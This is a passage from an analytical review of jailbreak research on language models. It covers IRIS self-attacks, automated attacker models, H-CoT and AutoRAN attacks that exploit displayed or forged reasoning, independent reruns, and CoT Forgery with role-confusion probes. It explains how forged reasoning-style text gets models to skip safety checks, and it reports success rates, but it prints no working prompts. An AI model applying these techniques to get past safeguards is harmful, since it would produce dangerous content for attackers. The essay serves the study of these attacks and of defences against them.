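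The first stage, explaining and rewriting together, contributed more against the other OpenAI models. Against GPT-4, the most successful replacement text was the stock refusal, and the full attack's success rate was 40 points higher. Against the January release of GPT-4 Turbo, no replacement got above 14% and the full attack reached 86%, so most of the attack's success depended on the first stage. Without the missing run, we can't tell how much of these gaps is due to the explanation. Ramesh and colleagues suggest that the model would refuse every rewrite unless it had first explained itself, in which case the whole gap depends on the explanation. But if the model would usually have agreed anyway, the gap comes from the rewriting and the repeated attempts.

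### Is a model its own best attacker?

Ramesh and colleagues also tested each GPT model's finished prompts on the other model. GPT-4's prompts succeeded on 98% of requests against GPT-4 and 78% against GPT-4 Turbo. GPT-4 Turbo's prompts succeeded on 92% against GPT-4 Turbo and 76% against GPT-4. Both sets of prompts worked better against the model that produced them, which the paper calls a self-jailbreak effect.

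Self-knowledge isn't needed to explain the drop, though. When a model attacks itself, the program keeps requesting new prompts until that model answers one, so the finished prompts have already worked on that model but haven't been tested on the other. Prompts from a third model would show the same advantage on whichever model the program used to select them. A fairer comparison would have GPT-4 write prompts for GPT-4 Turbo round by round, using GPT-4 Turbo's refusals as feedback.

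The final step also complicates the comparison, because the team ran it on the new target after each transferred prompt. GPT-4's prompts succeeded on 78% of requests against GPT-4 Turbo, but the final step with a harmless answer had succeeded on 80% without any rewritten prompt. GPT-4's prompts may therefore have contributed nothing to the 78%.

The evidence from Claude 3 Opus is clearer, because the final step never succeeded against it with any of the replacement texts. Prompts refined by GPT-4 Turbo succeeded on 80% of requests against Opus and 92% against Sonnet, while those refined by GPT-4 succeeded on 72% against Opus and 94% against Sonnet. The rewritten prompt therefore mattered a great deal for Opus. Although the Claude models resisted the refinement stage, they were still vulnerable to prompts that another company's model had refined.

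In *Jailbreaking to Jailbreak*, Kritz, Robinson and colleagues (2025) also found that some models attack much more readily than others. They got commercial models to act as attackers against other models and against copies of themselves. The June 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept reverting to refusal. OpenAI's o3 also expressed reservations, but mostly after the target had replied, when they no longer hindered the attack. DeepSeek-R1 misread the assignment as a harmful request addressed to itself and refused.

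On 50 HarmBench behaviours, newer models were generally better than older ones at jailbreaking copies of themselves. Over twelve months, the success rate of these self-attacks rose by 28% for Anthropic's models and by 66% for both Google's and OpenAI's. Kritz and colleagues point out that a low rate may mean either that the target is robust or that the attacker is incompetent. A model is not always its own best attacker. Of the attackers they tried against Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which included Claude 3.5 Sonnet itself, o3 had the highest success rate, at 60.5%.

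No attacker in these experiments produced a useful prompt in the first round, before it had seen a reply from the target. This supports a loose form of the diagnostic account, in which information about a failure helps the attacker fix it. But the attackers got that information from the target's replies and an outside judge's comments, not by asking the target to explain itself.

OpenAI has since trained an attacker model, described in *GPT-Red* (2026), through self-play, in which models train by competing with one another. OpenAI used it to harden GPT-5.6, which mainly became more resistant to prompt injection, where an attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads. GPT-Red has so far had less training on multi-turn attacks and on jailbreaks that seek forbidden content, the two features that define IRIS.

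### The rise from Llama 3 to Llama 3.1

Ramesh and colleagues say better instruction following explains why jailbreak success rose from 18% on Llama 3 8B to 94% on Llama 3.1 70B, but the two models differ in both size and generation. Going from 8 to 70 billion parameters added 26 percentage points in Llama 3 and 32 in Llama 3.1. Moving from Llama 3 to Llama 3.1 added 44 points at the smaller size and 50 at the larger, so whatever Meta changed between the two releases mattered more than size. Llama 3.1 8B (62%) was also easier to jailbreak than Llama 3 70B (44%), which has almost nine times as many parameters. Instruction following can explain this only if the smaller model was better at it, and the paper reports no measurements of that.

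The main alternative explanation is a change in safety training. *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* identifies Llama 3 8B as one of four early Llama models that were much more robust than their general ability would predict. It suggests that Meta had trained the model on examples of attacks, and finds that later Llama releases lost the advantage. This could explain much of the rise from 18% to 62% at the smaller size, but not the rise from 44% to 94% at the larger size, because Llama 3 70B was not one of the four.

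The same work fits a curve that predicts attack success from the difference in ability between attacker and target:

$$\operatorname{logit}(\mathrm{ASR})=k\,\delta+b,\qquad \delta=\operatorname{logit}(a)-\operatorname{logit}(t).$$

Here $a$ and $t$ are the attacker's and target's scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, and $\operatorname{logit}(p)=\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$. The median curve has $k=1.73$ and $b=-0.79$. In a self-attack the gap is always zero, so the curve gives the same success rate for every model:

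$$\frac{1}{1+e^{0.79}}\approx 31\%.$$

IRIS self-attacks did not work about equally well on weak and strong models, as they should have if ability were all that mattered. One likely reason is that the curve comes from unlocked attackers, so it leaves out differences in willingness to write attacks. Newer Llama models may have been more willing to follow the procedure, which would be close to what Ramesh and colleagues propose.

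But a growing vulnerability to the final step would produce the same rise, and the paper reports no ablations on Llama models. Such a vulnerability can appear quickly. The final step's success rate when applied to a harmless answer rose from 14% to 80% between the January and April releases of GPT-4 Turbo.

### Reasoning models as attackers

A reasoning model plans before it writes, even if no one asks it to explain a refusal first. In *Large reasoning models are autonomous jailbreak agents*, Hagendorff, Derner and Oliver (2026) gave four reasoning models detailed instructions to jailbreak other models, then let them work on their own. Each attacker held ten-turn conversations with nine target models about 70 harmful requests. The overall success rate was 97.14%.

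That figure means that 68 of the 70 requests got the highest harm score at least once. Every request had 360 chances, from 36 pairings of attacker and target with ten replies each, so the rate for any particular pairing was lower, often by a lot. The results by attacker count the requests for which at least one of the nine targets gave a top-scoring reply:

| Attacker | Requests with a top score |
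|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 90% |
| Grok 3 Mini | 87% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 71% |
| Qwen3 235B | 13% |

Results varied even more between targets. At least one attacker got a top-scoring reply from DeepSeek-V3 on 90% of requests and from GPT-4o on 61%, but from Claude 4 Sonnet on only two requests (3%). Top scores made up a small share of all replies in every subject area, from 2.3% on drugs to 7.9% on cybercrime.

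Three models scored the replies from 0 to 5, where 5 meant detailed guidance that a layperson could follow. Two of the judges, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 3, were also among the targets. The judges agreed only moderately on exact scores, with an average Cohen's kappa of 0.516 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). Hagendorff and colleagues also scored 100 random replies, and their averages closely matched the judges'. This supports the judges' scoring overall, but it is weaker evidence for the success rate, which depends only on scores of 5, because few of the 100 replies would have received that score.

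Hagendorff and colleagues tested whether reasoning made the difference by giving the same instructions to DeepSeek-V3, which is not a reasoning model. Only 4 of 900 replies got the top score, and the team concluded that reasoning is essential to high success rates. One model and ten requests are weak evidence for that conclusion. Qwen3 235B, a reasoning model, also did badly, partly because it revealed its plans and sometimes began to defend the target. In IRIS, GPT-4 wrote effective prompts against itself even though it is not a reasoning model. Reasoning may matter more when the attacker has to plan a whole conversation than when a program controls each step.

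*Jailbreak-R1* (2025) compares telling an attacker model to think before writing each prompt with training it to do so. The instruction alone did not raise the attacker's success rate. After fine-tuning on examples that included such thinking, the attacker did better with thinking than without it. The instruction-only result is the nearest published substitute for the missing IRIS run, because IRIS also gets its explanation through an instruction alone. The comparison is loose, since planning an attack is a different task from explaining a refusal. If the finding applies to IRIS, the explanation probably does little to improve the rewritten prompts, and whatever it adds comes from making the model willing to write them.

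## Attacks that return displayed reasoning to reasoning models

IRIS asks the target model for an explanation after it refuses. By early 2025, users of several reasoning models could see the reasoning without asking for it. DeepSeek displayed R1's full reasoning trace, ChatGPT displayed a summary of o1's, and Google displayed the reasoning of Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking. This made the models easier to understand, but it also let someone who sent a harmful request see the model's reasoning about it.

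A reasoning trace is better evidence of why a model refused than an explanation written afterwards, because the trace comes before the answer and helps shape it. In IRIS, GPT-4's after-the-fact explanation could be no more than a plausible guess at what had caused the refusal. A trace may still leave things out, and a summary of it certainly does.

### Disclosure and imitation

A displayed trace can reveal why a model refused, and an attacker can then respond to that reason. Suppose the bookshop assistant refuses to reveal a novel's ending and writes in its trace that the customer may not have finished the book. The customer can reply that they finished it last week. If they had seen only the refusal, they would have had to guess the reason, as the attacker model does in PAIR.

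An attacker can also use a trace to learn how the model's reasoning sounds and imitate it, much as the customer in the earlier example wrote a passage in the assistant's style. Imitation relies on role confusion, models' tendency to attribute text to the speaker it sounds like.

Attacks that rely on disclosed reasoning need the target's own trace, so a company can prevent them by hiding it. Attacks that imitate the target's reasoning may still work, because a different model's reasoning may sound similar enough.

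### May I answer, and how?

Kuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *H-CoT*, describe an attack that works mainly by imitation. The name stands for Hijacking Chain-of-Thought. They divide a reasoning trace into a justification phase, in which the model considers whether its policy allows an answer, and an execution phase, in which it works out what the answer should be. For a request $x$ and a final answer $O(x)$, they write the sequence as

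$$x\to T_{J1}\to T_{J2}\to\dots\to T_{E1}\to T_{E2}\to\dots\to O(x),$$

where the $T_J$ are pieces of justification and the $T_E$ are pieces of execution. Real traces can switch back and forth between the two. If the justification phase ends in a decision to refuse, there is usually no execution phase.

Kuo and colleagues first tried to interfere with the justification by giving o1 text, in the style of its own reasoning, which claimed that the request complied with policy. The model still identified the request as harmful and refused. They then supplied text that resembled the execution phase and made no claim about permission, and o1 usually complied. Adding the false justification to this text made the attack fail again.

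Imitating o1's style was therefore not enough, since the false justifications did that too. Kuo and colleagues conclude that execution-style text leads the model to skip the justification phase. This is plausible, but the evidence is weak. They give no success rate for the false justifications, and o1's interface displayed only a summary of its reasoning, so the model could have done a safety check that users didn't see. Execution-style text also adds material about the task. They did not give o1 the same material in a different style, which would have shown how much the resemblance to reasoning contributed.

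### What H-CoT achieved

Kuo and colleagues wrote a test set, Malicious-Educator, with 50 requests on ten subjects that include terrorism, human trafficking and cybercrime. Each request claims an educational purpose but asks for detailed criminal methods. They chose requests that o1 refused, so o1's near-perfect refusal rate on the plain requests partly reflects that selection. The selection leaves out requests that o1 would have answered anyway, so it doesn't make the attack look more effective.

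They sent each request ten times to o1 and o3-mini and five times to the other models. The table gives the share of all attempts that succeeded:

| Target | Plain request | With H-CoT |
|---|---|---|
| o1 | 0.8% | 94.6% |
| o1-pro | 1.2% | 97.6% |
| o3-mini | 8.4% | 98.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79.2% | 96.8% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 91.6% | 100% |

This is a stricter measure than the one for IRIS, which counted a request as a success if any round of rewriting worked. Kuo and colleagues summarise their results as refusals falling from 98% to under 2% in some cases, but on average between 2.0% and 5.4% of attempts on the three OpenAI models still failed. On o1, the success rate ranged from 75% for sexual crime to 100% for human trafficking.

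The answers were also more harmful than those from older attacks. An OpenAI model rated each answer from 0 to 5, and failed attempts scored 0, so dividing the average rating by the success rate gives the average for successful attempts. SelfCipher, an earlier attack that disguises the request as if it were in code, succeeded in 32.0% of attempts on o1 with an average rating of 0.50, or about 1.6 per success, so many of its successes were probably of little use to anyone. H-CoT averaged 4.30, or about 4.5 per success.

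DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini already answered most of the plain requests, so the attack had much less room to increase their compliance. Gemini's new answers also picked up incidental features of the supplied reasoning, such as an eager opening or the number of items in a list. Persuasion alone would not explain a matching list length. This looks more like a model continuing or copying a text, although Kuo and colleagues attribute it to Gemini's strong tendency to follow instructions.

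The o3-mini result shows that the attack depended little on seeing the target's own trace. Kuo and colleagues reached o3-mini through OpenAI's API, which displayed no reasoning, so they used material based on o1's reasoning. They describe o3-mini as somewhat less vulnerable than o1, but their figures show a higher success rate for o3-mini (98.0%) than for o1 (94.6%). Material based on o1's reasoning also worked on the few requests that DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini had refused every time.

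### An analogy from information theory

To explain why execution-style text works and false justifications don't, Kuo and colleagues suppose that a reasoning model has two competing objectives. When it solves a problem, it tries to reduce its uncertainty about how to proceed:

$$\min_{T_E} H(T_E\mid x).$$

Here $H$ is entropy, a measure of uncertainty, which is high when many continuations seem about equally likely. When the model checks safety, it tries to match its justification to a fixed policy:

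$$\max_{T_J} I\big([x,T_J],\,\text{safety policy}\big).$$

$I$ is mutual information, which measures how much one thing tells you about another.

On this account, a false justification is easy to catch because it makes a specific claim that the model can compare with its policy. Execution-style text contains no such claim, so the model would have to check a whole line of reasoning while the text is already steering it towards an answer.

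Kuo and colleagues call this an analogy, not a formal proof, and they measured neither quantity. The second expression can't be taken literally, because mutual information describes how two things vary together, and a fixed policy doesn't vary, so its mutual information with anything is zero. The analogy still suggests a sensible hypothesis, that a claim of permission prompts a check while work already under way does not. This fits the result that adding a false justification spoiled the attack on o1.

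DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini fit the pattern less well. Kuo and colleagues left justification text in the material for those models, and it did not trigger refusals. They suggest that the models' developers gave safety a lower priority in training than OpenAI did. But both models answered most of the plain requests, so they had little tendency to refuse that the text could trigger.

In *AutoRAN*, Liang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) later tried to measure a shift of this kind. They took two kinds of opening from a small model's reasoning. In the first kind, written after plain harmful requests, the model deliberated about safety. In the second, written after attack prompts, it started on the task. They then calculated how likely the model was to produce each opening after each kind of prompt. Replacing the plain request with the attack prompt made each token of the safety openings about five times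 less likely on average, and each token of the task openings about seventeen times more likely.

The direction of that shift is close to guaranteed. A model will on average find its own text more likely after the prompt that produced it than after some other prompt. If $a$ is the attack prompt, $r$ the plain request and $c$ an opening written in response to $a$, then

$$\mathbb{E}_{c\sim p(\cdot\mid a)}\big[\log p(c\mid a)-\log p(c\mid r)\big]=D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p(\cdot\mid a)\,\|\,p(\cdot\mid r)\big)\ge 0.$$

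The right-hand side is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far apart two distributions are. It is never negative, so two different harmless prompts would pass the same test. Only the size of the shift is informative, and Liang and colleagues did not compare it with the shift between harmless prompts. They also used only ten requests and measured the shift on the model that wrote their attacks instead of on a commercial target.

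### AutoRAN and its judges

H-CoT needed considerable manual work, whereas AutoRAN is automated. When a target model refuses and displays its reasoning, AutoRAN uses that reasoning as feedback for the next attempt. Unlike PAIR's attacker model, AutoRAN's therefore has the target's stated reasons for refusing.

The attacker model is a version of Qwen3-8B, a small open model, modified so that it hardly ever refuses. It also judges the attack, rating each answer from 1 to 10. The attack stops at the first rating of 7 or more, or after ten attempts. By this measure, AutoRAN succeeded on every request from AdvBench, HarmBench and StrongREJECT, against every target.

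A score of 100% here means that the attacker model was eventually satisfied every time. As TAP had shown, a weak judge can stop the search too early, so Liang and colleagues had other judges rate the same answers. These are the results on 50 HarmBench requests:

| Target | Attacker model | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Llama Guard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 100% | 100% | 98% | 86% |
| o3 | 100% | 94% | 96% | 72% |
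| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 100% | 88% | 94% | 62% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 100% | 92% | 94% | 66% |

Across all three test sets, AutoRAN's success rates ranged from 88% to 100% with GPT-4o as the judge and from 62% to 96% with Llama Guard. Llama Guard's figures may be too low, since it missed many real jailbreaks in Chao and colleagues' test. But part of the disagreement is about what should count as success. HarmBench sometimes asks for a finished product, such as a complete persuasive article, and AutoRAN tends to get a structured outline, which a judge can reasonably call a success or a failure.

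The disclosed reasoning contributed little to the attack's success. Most attacks on o3 and Gemini 2.5 Flash succeeded at the first attempt, before there was any refusal to learn from. o4-mini resisted the first attempt more often, and on HarmBench 28% of the successful attacks on it used reasoning from a refusal. Yet when Liang and colleagues ran the attack without access to the target's reasoning, the success rate on HarmBench, as judged by GPT-4o, fell only from 100% to 96% against o4-mini and from 92% to 86% against Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Across all three test sets, the success rate fell by 2 to 6 percentage points, and the attack needed slightly more attempts.

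In the experiment, seeing the models' reasoning saved AutoRAN a little time and let it succeed on a few more requests, but in most cases the attack also worked with the reasoning hidden. This doesn't support the claim, made in an appendix to the same paper, that many attacks on the more robust models would fail if their reasoning were hidden.

### The rerun

Zhao, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Hijacking*, tested both attacks again. They wrote their own implementations, following the original settings, and used 100 HarmBench requests with Gemini 2.5 Pro as the judge. The success rates were far lower:

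| Target | H-CoT | AutoRAN |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60% | 69% |
| o4-mini | 65% | 47% |
| Grok 3 Mini | 66% | 61% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 11% | 5% |

Zhao and colleagues did the rerun independently of the teams behind H-CoT and AutoRAN, but they had an interest in the result because they were introducing a rival attack. Their attack scored between 94% and 100% on the same four models. Researchers have more reason to tune their own attack carefully than the ones they compare it with.

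Even so, these figures are hard to dismiss, because the rerun used the same judge and the same requests for all the attacks, which neither original paper did. The rerun undermines the impression that these attacks work nearly every time on nearly any reasoning model, but a success rate of around 60% against three commercial models is still a serious failure of their safeguards.

### Where the missing successes went

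Differences between judges are a likely reason that reported success rates vary. AutoRAN's success rate against Gemini 2.5 Flash ranged from 62% to 100% depending on the judge. In *Reasoning as an Attack Surface*, Li, Qin and colleagues (2026) used four models to rate the results of their own attack on o3-mini. The success rate was 80% with Qwen-Max as the judge, 90% with GPT-4o, and 100% with Grok 3 and GPT-5. The threshold for success also differs between papers. Liang and colleagues describe H-CoT as counting any score above 0, while Li and colleagues require at least 3 out of 5.

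The choice of requests matters too, at least on some models. Li and colleagues ran H-CoT on a 50-request subset of AdvBench and on Malicious-Educator, with GPT-4o as the judge throughout:

| Target | AdvBench subset | Malicious-Educator |
|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 54% | 98% |
| o3-mini | 86% | 90% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 92% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 90% | 96% |

H-CoT did better on Malicious-Educator, the set of requests from its original paper, in every comparison, though the difference was large only on o1-mini. Poorghaffar Aghdam, Yıldırım and Sav (2026) also tested H-CoT on these requests in *BRAINWASHEDLLM*. Against four open models, it succeeded on 90% to 98% of them within five tries. This is close to the original result, even though the team had its own attack, which did no better than H-CoT on any of the four models. The high rates on Malicious-Educator therefore seem to be real,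 but they don't carry over reliably to other requests.

The rerun of H-CoT also used entirely different models from the original experiment. Kuo and colleagues tested none of the four models in Zhao and colleagues' table, and their o3-mini was an early-access version that OpenAI had provided for safety testing. A model's behaviour can also change while its name stays the same. Kuo and colleagues found that o1 had become noticeably less safe between January and February 2025. They wondered whether OpenAI had traded safety for performance under pressure from DeepSeek, but their only evidence was the timing.

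H-CoT's fall from over 94% to between 60% and 66% on three of the four models isn't very hard to explain, since the judge, requests and models were all different. AutoRAN's drop is harder to explain because one pair of tests was nearly the same. Both teams attacked o4-mini with HarmBench requests, but Liang and colleagues' external judges put the success rate between 86% and 100%, while Zhao and colleagues got 47%.

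Chance doesn't explain the difference, because the 95% Wilson intervals don't overlap. The interval for 47 successes out of 100 is 38% to 57%. For Llama Guard's 86% of 50 requests, the lowest of Liang and colleagues' figures for this pairing, it is 74% to 93%. Liang and colleagues also got nearly the same rate on a fresh set of 50 HarmBench requests, so a lucky selection of requests is unlikely.

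Both teams also ran a third attack, Mousetrap, which disguises a request by putting it through a series of transformations. On o4-mini with HarmBench, Liang and colleagues got 26% and Zhao and colleagues got 25%. If Zhao and colleagues had used a much stricter judge or a much safer version of o4-mini, Mousetrap should have scored lower in their test too. The agreement could be a coincidence, but it makes differences in judge or model version less convincing as explanations and points towards the way Zhao and colleagues implemented AutoRAN. The judge could still have contributed, since a strict one might mark down AutoRAN's outlines more than Mousetrap's answers.

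The results for Claude are harder to interpret. AutoRAN had a 92% success rate on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, as judged by GPT-4o, but only 5% in the rerun on its successor, Claude Sonnet 4. H-CoT reached only 11% on Claude Sonnet 4. A poor implementation might explain some of these low rates, but the same implementation reached 47% to 69% elsewhere. Claude Sonnet 4 also rarely gave a top-scoring answer to Hagendorff and colleagues' attackers, so it was probably much harder to attack by these methods. Zhao and colleagues' own attack still succeeded on 94% of requests, so the model resisted only certain kinds of attack.

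### Successors in 2026

Li and colleagues' attack, AE-CoT, replaces H-CoT's fixed material with an automated search. On the AdvBench subset, its success rate against GPT-5 was 54%, compared with 36% for H-CoT. Poorghaffar Aghdam and colleagues prepared their attack without querying the target model and succeeded on 74% to 98% of requests within five tries, but only against open models, where an attacker can place text directly in the space reserved for the model's reasoning.

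Results on the newest models tested in these papers show no clear trend. AE-CoT succeeded on 80% of a set of AdvBench requests against Gemini 3 Pro and on 50% against GPT-5. AutoRAN scored between 86% and 94% on Gemini 3, as judged by a GPT model. Google's model looks more vulnerable than OpenAI's here, although no one has published a comparison of AutoRAN on both. Both companies have since released stronger models.

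## Why models trust text that resembles their own reasoning

In the attacks on reasoning models, the forged text is inside the user's message and is marked as the user's. Ye and colleagues tried to explain why models still treat it as their own reasoning. They started with CoT Forgery, an attack they had developed for a contest OpenAI held in late 2025, and then examined a model's internal activations to find out which speaker the model attributed the forged text to.

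### What the labels are for

Early language models had no roles. Asked for the sum of 1 and 1, a model might reply with another sum, because it had learned only to continue text. As Ye and colleagues recount, people got answers by laying out their prompts as a script, with a line for the user and a line for the assistant. Developers later turned these lines into formal markers that software inserts and users cannot type, and added further roles as they needed them. In the bookshop example, the roles would look like this:

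| Role | Example | Intended authority |
|---|---|---|
| System | The rule against revealing endings | Outranks the user and tools |
| User | The customer's question | Gives instructions, but may be hostile |
| Tool | A plot summary from a website | Supplies information and gives no orders |
| Reasoning | Notes on whether the rule applies | The model acts on its conclusions |
| Answer | The reply that the customer reads | The model stands by it and continues from it |

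Reasoning has its own role because it needs room for false starts, while an answer should be clean and short, and training that rewards one style tends to penalise the other. The model also has to rely on its reasoning when it answers, since re-deriving every conclusion would make the earlier reasoning useless.

That reliance makes the role valuable to an attacker. The assistant can doubt a customer who says that spoilers are allowed today, but if it mistakes the same sentence for the conclusion of its own reasoning, the question already looks settled.

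### Measuring which role a model perceives

Behaviour alone can't show whether a model has confused two roles. If a model obeys a command on a web page, it may have mistaken the command for the user's, or it may have identified it as web text and obeyed anyway. Ye and colleagues therefore used a linear probe, a simple classifier that takes a model's activations as input.

They couldn't train the probe on ordinary conversations, where user text both carries the user label and sounds like a user. Instead they took 250 passages of web text and put each one, word for word, under each of the five labels. The wording was the same every time, so the probe could learn only from the effect of the label on the activations. For a token $t$ with activations $h_t$, the probe gives each role $r$ a probability:

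$$P(r\mid h_t)=\frac{e^{w_r\cdot h_t+b_r}}{\sum_{s}e^{w_s\cdot h_t+b_s}},\qquad \mathrm{CoTness}(t)=P(\text{reasoning}\mid h_t).$$

The weights $w_r$ and $b_r$ come from training, and the sum runs over all the roles. CoTness is the probe's estimate of the probability that the model represents a token as its own reasoning. Userness is the same measure for the user role.

The first test used a conversation about growing tomatoes with gpt-oss-20b, an open reasoning model from OpenAI. With the correct labels, the model's reasoning averaged 85% CoTness, and the user's text averaged 3%. When Ye and colleagues removed every label, the reasoning still scored 83%. When they labelled the whole conversation as user text, the reasoning scored 85% CoTness and only 2% Userness.

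Ye and colleagues then applied the probe to CoT Forgery attacks on the 313 StrongREJECT requests. Although the forged reasoning was in the user's message, it averaged 79% CoTness, compared with 68% for the model's genuine reasoning. They suggest that the imitations score higher because they exaggerate the features that the model associates with reasoning.

### Style against argument

To test whether models weighed the justifications in the forged reasoning, Ye and colleagues replaced them with absurd ones, such as the colour of the user's shirt. The absurd versions succeeded 60% of the time, nearly as often as the plausible ones, at 63%.

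A language model then reworded each forgery in ordinary prose, keeping the argument but removing the style, and the average success rate across six models fell from 61% to 10%. On gpt-oss-20b, the reworded text averaged 29% CoTness and 63% Userness, so the probe mostly identified it correctly as the user's. Smaller changes had smaller effects; replacing one two-word phrase cut the success rate on that model by 19 percentage points.

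Persuasion explains these two results poorly. If the text worked by persuading the model, it should have become less effective when its reasons were made ridiculous and kept most of its effect when only the wording changed, but the opposite happened. However, rewording changes many things at once, so the experiment shows that style matters but not that it matters because the model mistakes the text for its own reasoning.

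To connect confusion with compliance, Ye and colleagues pooled the 313 original forgeries with their 313 reworded versions and sorted them by CoTness. Attacks succeeded 9% of the time in the lowest group and 90% in the highest. This may be weaker evidence that more confusion leads to more compliance than it appears, because pooling could produce much of the increase by itself. The low end would consist mainly of reworded texts, which rarely work, and the high end of originals, which often do.

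The paper's main results put the original texts' success rate on gpt-oss-20b above 80%, but a later table gives 61%. If the higher figure is right, the difference between the original and reworded texts accounts for nearly all of the rise from 9% to 90%. The lower figure would leave more of the rise unexplained.

### Cause or symptom

Mogford, a professional red-teamer (someone who attacks systems to test them), repeated the work on gpt-oss-20b with 16 harmful requests. The main effects went in the same direction as in the original work. But when Mogford compared only texts of the same style, CoTness no longer predicted which attacks would succeed. About 95% of the internal difference between the original and reworded forgeries also lay outside the directions the probe measures.

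The probe might therefore work like a thermometer, in Mogford's comparison, which detects a fever without measuring its cause. Researchers can test this by steering, which means adding a chosen direction to the activations without changing the text. Mogford steered reworded forgeries until their CoTness reached about 93%, but they still succeeded only 25% of the time, compared with 75% for forgeries in the original style at the same CoTness.

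Mogford then checked the method and found it too weak for that result to count as a refutation. Steering along a direction built specifically to separate compliance from refusal also barely changed the results, moving them by one request out of 16 in one test and two in another. Replacing all the activations of the forged passage cut the success rate from 75% to 25%, but a random disturbance of the same size cut it just as much. Mogford withdrew the claim that role confusion merely accompanied the attacks' success without causing it, and left the question open.

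*Who is In Charge?*, a study of conflicts between instructions in different roles, reported a similar problem. Steering strengthened whichever instruction the model seemed more likely to follow, whatever role it came from, and steering in random directions also raised compliance.

Ye replied to Mogford that the paper's causal claim is about role confusion itself, and that the direction the probe finds is only a measurement of it. He compared the method to one economists use when they can't control a cause directly. They find something that shifts the cause, then check whether the outcome shifts too. The weak point of any such argument is the assumption that whatever shifts the cause affects the outcome in no other way.

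This assumption is easier to defend for a second experiment in the paper by Ye and colleagues, which tested commands hidden in web pages. The command's wording stayed the same across 212 versions, and only the surrounding text, which attributed the command to different sources, varied. Across 1,000 attempts, the success rate rose from 2% at the lowest Userness to 70% at the highest. After adjusting for the claimed source, each rise of 0.1 in Userness was associated with about 1.8 times the odds of success. Steering has since given some direct support here too. On the same model, pushing such a command's activations towards the user role made the attack succeed more often.

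Ye conceded to Mogford that an alternative explanation is harder to rule out for forged reasoning, because rewording changes many things at once. The causal account is therefore better supported for text that passes as the user's than for text that passes as the model's own reasoning, which is the case that matters for self-jailbreaks.

### What a probe leaves out

Ye and colleagues conclude that, inside the model, sounding like a role is indistinguishable from having that role. The probe doesn't quite show this. Suppose there were only two roles, reasoning and user, and that style and label made separate contributions to the log-odds of reasoning. If the style added 4 and the user label subtracted 2, the total would be 2, and CoTness would be

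$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-2}}\approx 88\%.$$

The numbers are invented, but they show how a probe can assign a high probability to reasoning while the label's contribution remains in the activations, where other parts of the model could in principle use it. Ye and colleagues' measurements across layers are consistent with this, since text with no labels often scored between correctly and wrongly labelled text. They describe the labels as weak offsets to a dominant style.

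Labels also strongly affect models in other settings. Ye and colleagues note that many models, when writing an answer, deny having produced reasoning, even though that reasoning is in their input and affects the answer. So a model can be highly sensitive to the boundary between reasoning and answer and still misclassify a passage that an attacker wrote.

In *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model can recognise text as its own. They inserted text from another source into the model's own turn, so that it was labelled as the model's. The text concerned harmless preferences, such as indie games or blockbusters, and argued for the option that the model normally rejects.

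When asked afterwards, Claude Opus 4.5 identified about 35% of the inserted reasoning passages as foreign, and it never misidentified its own text as foreign. It returned to its usual preference in 49% of trials. In 25% of all trials, it returned to that preference without identifying the text as foreign, and in 11% it identified the text as foreign but still followed it. Across eight models, detecting inserted reasoning was almost uncorrelated with resisting it ($r=0.08$).

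When another model rephrased the inserted reasoning, Anthropic's models detected it far more often but resisted it about as much as before. This is further evidence for Ye and colleagues' claim that models judge authorship by style, but it raises doubts about their claim that this judgement determines what models do. The evidence comes from trivial preferences, however, and a model may see no reason to reject an inserted opinion about video games. For closed models, the inserted reasoning also had to go in the visible reply instead of the hidden reasoning.

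### Which models the evidence covers

Ye and colleagues attacked more models than they probed, and they published CoTness only for gpt-oss-20b:

| Evidence | Models |
|---|---|
| CoTness | gpt-oss-20b |
| Userness and the equivalent for answers | gpt-oss-20b, gpt-oss-120b, Nemotron-3-Nano, Qwen3-30B-A3B |
| Main attack results, without probes for the closed models | gpt-oss-20b, gpt-oss-120b, o4-mini, three GPT-5 models |
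| Further attack results only | GLM-4.6, Kimi K2, MiniMax-M2 |

On all four probed models, text in a user's style kept between 76% and 88% Userness when it carried the tool label, which suggests that role confusion in general is widespread. The result for reasoning is less certain because the central measurement comes from gpt-oss-20b, a model on which the method works unusually well. Ye and colleagues say that few models separate the reasoning role as cleanly.

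CoT Forgery succeeded on more than 80% of requests against the two gpt-oss models and o4-mini, and on 74% to 92% against the three models from other companies. Against the GPT-5 family, it succeeded on 17% to 52%. Without access to the GPT-5 models' activations, outsiders can't tell whether they refuse more often because they identify roles more accurately or for some other reason.

The scoring may explain part of the gap. GPT-5 can give safe partial answers, and the judge in this experiment counted a relevant but harmless answer as a failed attack. So GPT-5 could have mistaken the forged reasoning for its own, given a harmless answer, and been scored as resisting the attack.

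### Why false justifications failed on o1

These results conflict with those of Kuo and colleagues, who found that false claims of permission failed against o1. Ye and colleagues' forgeries also argued that a request was permissible, and they worked even when the argument was absurd.

Kuo and colleagues may have written their false justifications in the wrong style, because they had only summaries of o1's reasoning to work from. Ye and colleagues imitated the way models actually reason, and their forgeries seldom succeeded when reworded. If o1's real reasoning sounded different from the summaries, Kuo and colleagues' justifications would have resembled those reworded forgeries, and o1 would have treated them as a user's claims about policy and checked them.

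This explains the failure well, but it doesn't explain Kuo and colleagues' success. They modelled the execution-style text in their working attack on the same summaries. If the summaries were too unlike real reasoning, that text should have failed too.

The successful text may have worked simply as material about the task, without needing to pass as o1's reasoning. If so, H-CoT depends much less on role confusion than CoT Forgery does, although Ye and colleagues list it among the attacks they believe exploit the same flaw.

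The two teams also tested different models, and neither tried the other's version of the attack on its own models. o1 could have been better than its successors at checking claims about policy. The requests differed too, and Kuo and colleagues gave no success rate for the false justifications, so the failure might be based on only a few attempts.

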